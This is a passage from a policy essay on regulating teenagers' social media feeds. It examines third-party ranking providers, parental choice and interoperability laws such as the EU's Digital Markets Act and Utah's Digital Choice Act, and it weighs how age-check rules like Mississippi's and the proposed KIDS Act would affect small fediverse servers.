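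Controlling the data is simpler. A law could stop platforms from sending minors' viewing time to outside rankers, which then couldn't use it directly. It could also forbid payments that rise with the time a child spends watching. The first rule would remove a means of making feeds more compulsive, and the second would remove a reason to do so, though neither would ensure that a ranker is good. A regulator could check compliance with both rules without judging any posts.

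Children's rankers would also need safety accreditation. On Bluesky, anyone can provide a feed, and the provider learns which accounts open it. An adult who wanted to find 13-year-olds could set up a feed about a game they like and see who used it. He could also gather their public posts without their knowledge, because a keyword feed includes matching posts even if their authors have never heard of the feed. One creator told Zhou and colleagues how a "complete stranger" could find a board game community this way and be invited to join, which is useful for adults who like board games but worrying on a service used by children.

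Full accreditation would drive away most hobbyists, because they wouldn't pay for an audit of something like a gardening feed. A platform could reduce the burden by fetching a simple feed's list of posts without revealing which child wanted it. Only providers that needed information about individual children would then have to identify themselves and pass checks on security and payment. These checks should not consider the ranker's opinions, because a government that accredited rankers according to which subjects they promoted would be licensing editors, and middleware would lose one of its main advantages under American law. The platform would also have to know which users were children, so this remedy would still require age checks.

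### Parents, schools and the child's own access

Parents seem the obvious people to choose a ranking provider for younger teenagers. Hogg and colleagues note that Section 230 already protects companies that make tools for restricting unwanted material, partly because Congress wanted to give parents more control. A parent can pick a calmer ranker without her daughter losing her account, friends or messages. If the parent would otherwise have refused to let her daughter join, the ranker gives the girl more access to information.

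But a parent can use the same power to keep a child from learning things. Keller recalls that under the failed rating scheme, one person might have used a list of blocked websites from her church, while another might have blocked most sexual material but kept health information recommended by Planned Parenthood. A parent could make either choice for a 15-year-old boy. If he is gay and his parents disapprove, a ranker that leaves out everything about homosexuality could be worse for him than a chronological feed, and he might not realise that anything was missing.

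The danger of letting parents choose the ranker depends on how much it controls. If it affects only recommendations, the child can still search, follow people and read what they post. If it also filters searches and removes posts from accounts the child follows, a parent can cut the child off almost completely. A law that gives parents this choice should therefore limit it to recommendations. The app should tell the child who ranks the feed and what kinds of post the ranker leaves out, and it should not show parents what the child searches for.

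The choice of rankers should also depend on the child's age. A 13-year-old might choose from a parent-approved list, while a 17-year-old could choose alone from any accredited ranker. This would give most parents some influence in the early years without letting them control what someone nearly old enough to vote can discover. It wouldn't protect a 13-year-old with hostile or abusive parents, so search and followed accounts should stay outside parents' control at every age.

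Schools could make it easier for pupils to switch rankers without missing what classmates are watching, because a whole class could agree to try the same one. Teachers could suggest a ranker and explain how it works. Making it compulsory would be harder to justify, because the school would then be choosing what pupils read at home. In the United States, a state school that did this would also face First Amendment objections that don't apply to a parent, because it would be acting as the government.

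Most parents and schools will probably not choose a ranking provider, so most children will get the default feed. If the default remains the platform's own feed, ranking providers will mainly help children whose parents already pay close attention to what they watch.

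## Interoperability and self-hosted feeds

An outside ranker can work only as long as the platform lets it. In 2018 the software developer Tracy Chou released Block Party, which let Twitter users block the sender of a death threat and everyone who had liked or reposted it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company sharply raised the price of its API, the interface that outside software uses to connect to a service, and Block Party had to abandon mass blocking (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025, *Improving Social Media with Middleware*).

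A government can reduce this dependence by requiring platforms to connect with other services (interoperability). Users can also avoid it by collecting and ordering posts with software they run themselves. Either approach could give a teenager a calmer feed without cutting her off from her friends or having a regulator decide what a good feed is. So far, though, the legal duties are narrow, and most self-hosted feeds can't access the posts teenagers most want to see.

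### Four kinds of openness

Proposals to open up social media often run together four different things.

| | What a teenager could do | What a parent could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting data: a user downloads her data or sends it to another company | Take her photos and posts to a new app | Help a child save her photos before closing an account | Her friends don't come with her |
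| Exchanging posts: rival networks pass posts and messages to each other | Leave Instagram and still see and answer friends who stayed | Choose a stricter network without isolating the child | Both networks have to handle privacy, blocking and deletion |
| Replacing a function: outside software takes over one job, such as ranking | Keep her account and change who orders the feed | Choose a filter or a screen-time tool | The platform controls the connection |
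| Building without permission: a developer makes a tool the platform hasn't approved | Empty or reorder her feed with a browser extension | Install the tool on a family computer | The company may block the tool or sue its maker |

Specialists call it "horizontal" interoperability when services exchange posts, and "vertical" interoperability when another provider replaces one of a service's functions. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "adversarial interoperability" for building a product that connects to a service without the owner's permission.

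Suppose Maya has 40 friends on a large platform and wants to move to a smaller one. An export gives her a copy of her own posts, but she will see new posts only from friends who also move. If the two networks exchange posts, she can move alone and keep all 40. If she can replace the large platform's ranking, she doesn't need to move. Reisman (2021), in *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons*, attributes the difference to network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it. They are strong for posting and reading, because everyone wants to be where their friends are, but weak for filtering. Maya's feed doesn't get worse if her classmates use a different ranker, although she may miss some of the videos they talk about.

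Some social networks already exchange posts. Mastodon is free software for running a small social network, and people on one Mastodon server can follow and reply to people on thousands of others. These servers and other compatible services make up the fediverse. Meta's Threads can also send posts there, but when Meta introduced the option in 2024, it was available only to adults with public profiles.

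### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest digital companies ("gatekeepers"), already gives Europeans a right to export their data. They can download their posts and likes from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, or authorise another company to fetch them, and more than 40 companies have built on these rules, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). A 16-year-old could use such a service to find out how many of the TikTok videos she liked were about dieting, but not to change what TikTok shows her next.

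Article 7 of the Act goes further for messaging by requiring WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rival services that ask to do so. New providers have entered the market as a result. The duty doesn't cover social networks, but lawmakers told the Commission to consider whether it should.

Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, wanted the Commission to extend the duty and go beyond it. Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* proposed letting users of dominant platforms replace core functions, including the ranking algorithm, with an independent service. Platforms would have to give competitors access on fair terms. Szymielewicz also wanted the Digital Fairness Act, then still to come, to let people connect to a platform with software of their choice, as users of third-party apps for Reddit and Twitter once could.

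In April 2026 the European Commission decided it was "too early" to extend Article 7. A contractor's study had found that connecting social networks is technically harder than connecting messaging services, and that users and businesses showed little demand for it. The Commission also said the messaging duty hadn't applied for long enough to draw conclusions from it.

Digital rights groups criticised the Commission's position. Writing for EFF in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up*, Gullo (2026) found it odd that the Commission cited complexity, since the internet already runs on complex, interoperable systems and the DMA requires interoperability for messaging despite the difficulties there. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the interoperability duty extended to social media "as soon as possible".

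Gullo is right that services can exchange posts, since the fediverse already does it. But most fediverse posts are public, whereas services connected to Instagram would have to respect its users' private accounts, close friends lists and blocks, even though strangers run those services. The Commission's wish to learn from messaging first is also reasonable, because gatekeepers had to comply only from March 2024. Low demand is a weaker reason, because few people ask for a feature they have never seen.

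These reasons have little bearing on replacing the ranking, the more relevant half of Szymielewicz's proposal. Sheikh (2026), in *How the EU Kids Act Can Promote Interoperability for Online Safety*, mentions a study of the DMA in which survey respondents were interested in outside tools for privacy, security and content moderation. People may want a better filter on Facebook even if they have little wish to follow Facebook friends from another network.

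An extended Article 7 would also not cover some of the apps teenagers use most. The Commission's review lists four social networks as gatekeepers (TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn), so Snapchat would not have to connect with other services.

The proposed KIDS Act takes a narrower approach. Sheikh explains that it would let guardians manage screen time and account settings and receive warnings about risks, and that on very large platforms they could do so through interoperable tools made by other companies. Sheikh hopes these tools will eventually include feeds and content filters, but the functions listed in the proposal don't include either. The proposal also gives the choice to the guardian, so it wouldn't help a teenager who wants a calmer feed but whose parent is uninterested.

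### Utah's law and the ACCESS Act

Utah has gone furthest in the United States. Its Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in July 2026, requires social media companies to offer an open interface that lets users share their data with other services. The data includes the social graph (a user's connections and interactions with them), and the receiving service can get updates as well as a single copy, which makes this more useful than an ordinary export. A user in Utah who moved to a new app could bring her list of friends and keep the two accounts synchronised, but she couldn't make the old platform use a different ranker.

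Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the ACCESS Act, a federal bill, in 2019. It would have required platforms with more than 100 million monthly American users to let people move their data, connect with competing services, and appoint an outside agent to manage their settings and content. Agents would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. A House committee approved a related bill in 2021, but Congress has never passed either.

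The agent could have been the most useful part for families. A parent who wants strict privacy settings now has to find them separately in each app and check them again after each redesign. An agent could do this for every app at once, and a 17-year-old could appoint one herself. But an agent would also have access to several of a child's accounts, so a breach there could be worse than a breach at one platform.

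### Zuckerman's suit against Meta

A developer who has no legal right to connect to a platform can still try to build a tool for its users. Louis Barclay wrote a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which automatically unfollowed all of a person's friends, groups and pages on Facebook. Unfollowing friends removes their posts from the feed without ending the friendship, so users could still look people up but had nothing to scroll through. In 2021 Facebook threatened Barclay with legal action and banned him from its services, and he withdrew the tool.

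Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wants to release a new version of the browser extension Unfollow Everything. In May 2024 he sued Meta, asking a federal court in California to rule in advance that the release would be lawful. His lawyers relied on Section 230's protection for people who supply tools for filtering unwanted material. The same law states a policy of encouraging technologies that give "individuals, families, and schools" more control over what they receive.

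The court dismissed the case that November because the tool didn't exist yet. Zuckerman and Brickman say that the court invited Zuckerman to return with working code, and that Meta has made such code difficult to write. Even if he won, Meta could keep changing its site to break the tool. A ruling in his favour would mainly protect developers from lawsuits, which matters a good deal to someone like Barclay, who faced a company with far more lawyers.

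The tool would do less for a teenager now than its name suggests, because it works on the list of accounts a person follows, and modern feeds draw heavily on posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. Someone who unfollowed every account on TikTok would still have a full "For You" feed.

Zuckerman and Brickman don't think every unauthorised tool deserves protection. They compare Block Party, which helped nearly everyone except harassers, with Grayjay, an app that gathers videos from eight platforms into one feed. Grayjay lets users sort the videos and keeps their viewing history on their own devices, which would suit a family that wants to avoid profiling. But it also blocks YouTube's advertisements, so the videos' creators earn nothing from those views. YouTube's lawyers have sent its developer two letters demanding that it stop.

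The proposal would require large platforms to offer an API at a price close to its cost. If deleting an account costs the platform $0.0001, for example, it couldn't charge an outside developer $1 for it. Users could get every post they are entitled to see, including any the platform's ranking would remove. The law would protect certain uses, including control over recommendations, and the FTC would deal with tools that harm people unfairly. These rules would have saved Block Party, and they would give the developer of a children's ranker some assurance that the platform couldn't charge too much for it to keep running.

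### Running a feed at home

A self-hosted feed needs less cooperation from platforms because it mostly uses posts that anyone can read. There are several ways to run one, listed below with rough costs.

| Set-up | What it can show | Skill needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS reader | Blogs, news sites, podcasts and some video channels | Installing an app and adding addresses | Free, or a few dollars a month |
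| Mastodon server | Posts from accounts its members follow across the fediverse | Running and updating a server, unless a hosting company does it, and moderating | About $5 to $20 a month for a household, plus a web address |
| Feed generator for Bluesky | Public Bluesky posts, in whatever order its owner programs | Programming, or getting a coding assistant to do it, and keeping a server running | A few dollars a month for a simple feed |
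| Ranker on the user's own device | Posts that have already reached the device | Little to install one, a lot to build one | Usually nothing beyond the device |

RSS is an old web standard that lets a site publish a list of its latest items. Reader software checks each list regularly and puts the new items in one place, usually newest first. Maya could follow her football club's news and a video channel about astronomy this way without an account. No company would have a record of everything she reads, although a video site could still track her when she opened a video there. She couldn't get her friend's school-trip photo, because Instagram and TikTok don't publish such lists, even for public accounts.

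A Mastodon server comes closer to replacing a social network. Its members can post, reply and message, and their home feed shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. A school could run one that connects only with servers it has approved. A $15-a-month server shared by thirty pupils would cost 50 cents each, but someone would have to install security updates, deal with bullying and answer complaints during the holidays. That person could also read the pupils' private messages, since Mastodon doesn't encrypt them end to end. A teenager whose parent runs the server could lose more privacy than they would on Instagram.

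A feed generator is the program behind a custom feed on Bluesky. Someone who runs one hosts only the ranking. A parent who can program could use Bluesky's template to make a feed of astronomy posts and posts from a daughter's friends that stops after 30 items. The parent could then tell from the server when she opened the feed, just as a commercial ranking provider could.

Rankers on the user's own device are the most private option and the only one that works on the big platforms without their help. Researchers have used browser extensions to reorder posts on X after the posts reached the browser. A small enough model could score posts on the device, so nobody else would learn which ones it had hidden from, for example, a girl recovering from anorexia. But teenagers do most of their scrolling on phones, which keep apps separate from one another, so a browser extension can't reorder the feed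 in the Instagram app. These rankers also stop working when the platform changes how its pages are built, until somebody repairs them.

Few 14-year-olds will host their own feed, and those who scroll compulsively are probably the least likely to. A school, a library or a keen parent could more realistically host one for a group.

### Leaving without losing friends

Zuckerman and Brickman borrow two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. A dissatisfied customer can complain ("voice") or go elsewhere ("exit"). Neither works very well for Facebook's users, because complaints from people who don't pay carry little weight, and users who leave can take their posts but can't bring their friends with them.

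Leaving a network would be much easier if networks exchanged posts. This matters because the best argument for account bans is that a family can't act alone. A 13-year-old could use a service with no recommendations and still see her classmates' photos and plans, without the whole class having to leave together or the state having to make it leave. She would still miss whatever the algorithm was showing everyone else, so exchanging posts would weaken the peer pressure without ending it.

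Big platforms might also improve their own feeds if users could credibly threaten to leave. This is speculative, since no large social network has ever been required to connect with its rivals. Companies would have the most reason to change if the teenagers who left were the ones advertisers most want to reach.

Open networks protect users from some kinds of profiling but make others easier. People who run Mastodon servers have no reason to record how long anyone looks at a post, and most of what TikTok knows about a child comes from records like that. But open networks make other behaviour public. Anyone can collect likes from Bluesky's public stream, so a stranger could compile a list of what a particular teenager enjoys, which would be much harder on TikTok.

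Some supporters care more about who owns the network. Evan Prodromou, who co-wrote the ActivityPub standard, argues in *The EU Kids Act Must Consider The Fediverse* (2026) for social networks on European territory that stay connected to the rest of the world through open standards. But open networks may not escape control by one company. Open Rights Group's *Making platforms accountable* (2025) generally favours interoperability as a remedy, but includes a section on whether Bluesky can become fully decentralised. Most of Bluesky's users still depend on servers that the company runs.

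### Security, leaked contacts and abuse

Connecting a platform to outside software also creates a way for users' data to leave it. Zuckerman and Brickman describe Reports+, an app with 339,000 ratings in Apple's store that promises to reveal an Instagram user's "secret admirers". People have warned online that it collects Instagram passwords. Such an app could easily appeal to a 14-year-old, and a law that required Instagram to accept outside apps would need some way to keep out ones like this.

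A user's contacts are at risk even if she chooses her apps carefully. The personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal collected information on 87 million Facebook users, and Facebook then restricted what outside developers could get. Zuckerman and Brickman consider the restrictions understandable, but say platforms now often assume that developers mean harm. Under a law like Utah's, a teenager who moved her social graph to a careless new app would hand over her friends' names as well as her own. Lawmakers could limit this by letting the new app match her only with people who have also agreed to be found there, although she would then find fewer of her friends there.

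Interoperability could make it harder to keep dangerous adults away from children. If Instagram removed a man for approaching 13-year-olds, he could open an account on another network and contact them from there. Instagram could block him again, or refuse all messages from a server that tolerated such behaviour, as fediverse servers often do. But another company would hold the records of his identity and history. The safest form of interoperability for children would probably limit what they receive from other networks to posts from friends.

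Small servers have had serious problems with abuse. In 2023 David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory scanned about 325,000 posts from some of the largest fediverse servers over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse. Large platforms have such material too, but they have specialised staff and automatic tools for finding it, while many fediverse servers rely on volunteers.

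A related objection is that there may be nobody who can take responsibility for a child's safety. Hof (2026), in *The Platform, Singular*, imagines a regulator writing to remind providers that strangers must not be able to see a minor's posts. For Instagram, the letter goes to Meta's office in Dublin, and Meta can change the setting to hide the posts everywhere on Instagram. For the fediverse, the regulator needs tens of thousands of letters and often doesn't know who runs a server. Operators who receive a letter control their own server but not the software or the apps that their members use. Even if an operator does everything possible, the server has already sent copies of a teenager's posts to the servers of all her followers, which belong to other people.

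Hof supports the fediverse but is frank here about its weaknesses. Email has the same structure, and few people think governments should ban children from using it. But a fediverse server that shows a public timeline introduces children to strangers, which email providers don't do.

### Bluesky and Mississippi

Age rules for large platforms can be very hard on small ones. A Mississippi law requires social media services to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor can have an account, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It makes no exception for small companies. In August 2025, after the Supreme Court let the state enforce the law during a legal challenge, Bluesky blocked its app for anyone who appeared to be in Mississippi.

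Bluesky said its small team couldn't spare the resources to build age checks, a consent process and systems for tracking which users were children. It had accepted Britain's rules, which required age checks only for certain content and features, but Mississippi's law required them for everyone before they could use the service. A mistake affecting 3,000 users could have cost Bluesky up to $30 million.

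The law was meant to protect minors, but the block applied to adults in the state as well. Users lost one of the few networks that let them choose who ranks their feed, while Instagram remained available. But Bluesky's decision applied only to its own app. Developers of other apps built on the same protocol could make their own decisions, and a determined teenager could read the same posts through one of those apps. Mastodon's developers said at the time that they had no way to apply age checks across servers run by other people.

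### What the KIDS Act would ask of volunteers

The same conflict is now under way in Europe. Hof points out that the design rules in the KIDS Act resemble a description of the fediverse. The Commission wants platforms to turn off engagement-based suggestions for minors and to avoid autoplay and rewards for frequent visits. Mastodon's developers have deliberately left out nearly all of these features. Yet small providers would find it almost impossible to comply with the rest of the proposal.

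The Digital Services Act exempts small and micro enterprises from its general duty to protect minors, but the KIDS Act doesn't exempt them, because the Commission says they "may equally provide harms to minors". A volunteer who runs a server for 100 people would have the same obligations as Instagram. Hof says operators currently can't connect to the certified age checks that the proposal requires, and couldn't treat adults normally until they had passed one. The proposal also forbids servers from sharing with each other which accounts belong to children. If a 15-year-old's post reached a friend on another server, that server's operator wouldn't know that the post came from a child and needed protection.

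Accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds would be harder still. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) describes "mini accounts" that children would use through a parent's account, with limits on their contacts and an hour of screen time a day. Meta can enforce the time limit because it makes the app. A Mastodon server can refuse new requests after an hour, but it can't stop a third-party app from displaying posts the app has already downloaded.

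Independent Federated Trust and Safety, a non-profit that supports people who moderate these services, surveyed more than 420 of them, with nearly six million accounts in total. It found that 65.5% ran at a monthly loss and 64.8% were informal projects with no legal existence of their own (IFTAS (2026)). If a certified age check cost each service €2,000 a year, a server with 100 members would pay €20 per member. A platform with 100 million users would pay 0.002 cents per user, and it has advertising revenue that the volunteer running the small server doesn't.

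IFTAS takes no position on age limits. It wants permanent exemptions for small registered non-profits and for volunteer-run services that aren't businesses. The second exemption matters more, because most services in its survey are unregistered. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, who read the proposal the day before its adoption, predicted "devastating effects" for the fediverse and noted that the Commission had exempted its own Mastodon server (Penfrat (2026)).

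The Commission's concern about harm is reasonable, since a predator needs only one badly run server. A complete exemption could also lead children who lose their Instagram accounts to move to the services with the fewest moderators. A better compromise would exempt small non-commercial servers from certified age checks and parental accounts, but still require them to carry out duties they can manage, such as removing illegal material, answering reports and blocking messages from strangers to children's accounts.

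IFTAS also suggests moving age controls to the device, so that a parent can block or limit an app once and thousands of volunteers don't each have to check ages. *Alternatives to the UK government's social media ban* (MattCASmith, 2026), a blogger's essay, makes a similar case for Britain. It recommends using the parental controls already on phones, which can block apps, limit time and impose a curfew, and regulating algorithmic feeds and infinite scroll more tightly for users of all ages. The essay doesn't discuss interoperability, but neither proposal would require small servers to collect identity documents. It concedes that device controls protect only children whose parents care enough to set them up and know how. These controls also work less well on the fediverse than on Instagram, because a child can open a Mastodon server in an ordinary browser.

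Feed limits burden small services much less than laws like Mississippi's do. A Mastodon server that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order has no addictive feed under New York's law, so its operator doesn't have to find out anyone's age. Britain's ban could still cover such a server, because an endless chronological feed is enough to meet its test, although Ofcom may leave small servers off its list. But New York's law doesn't address adults who message children on such a server.
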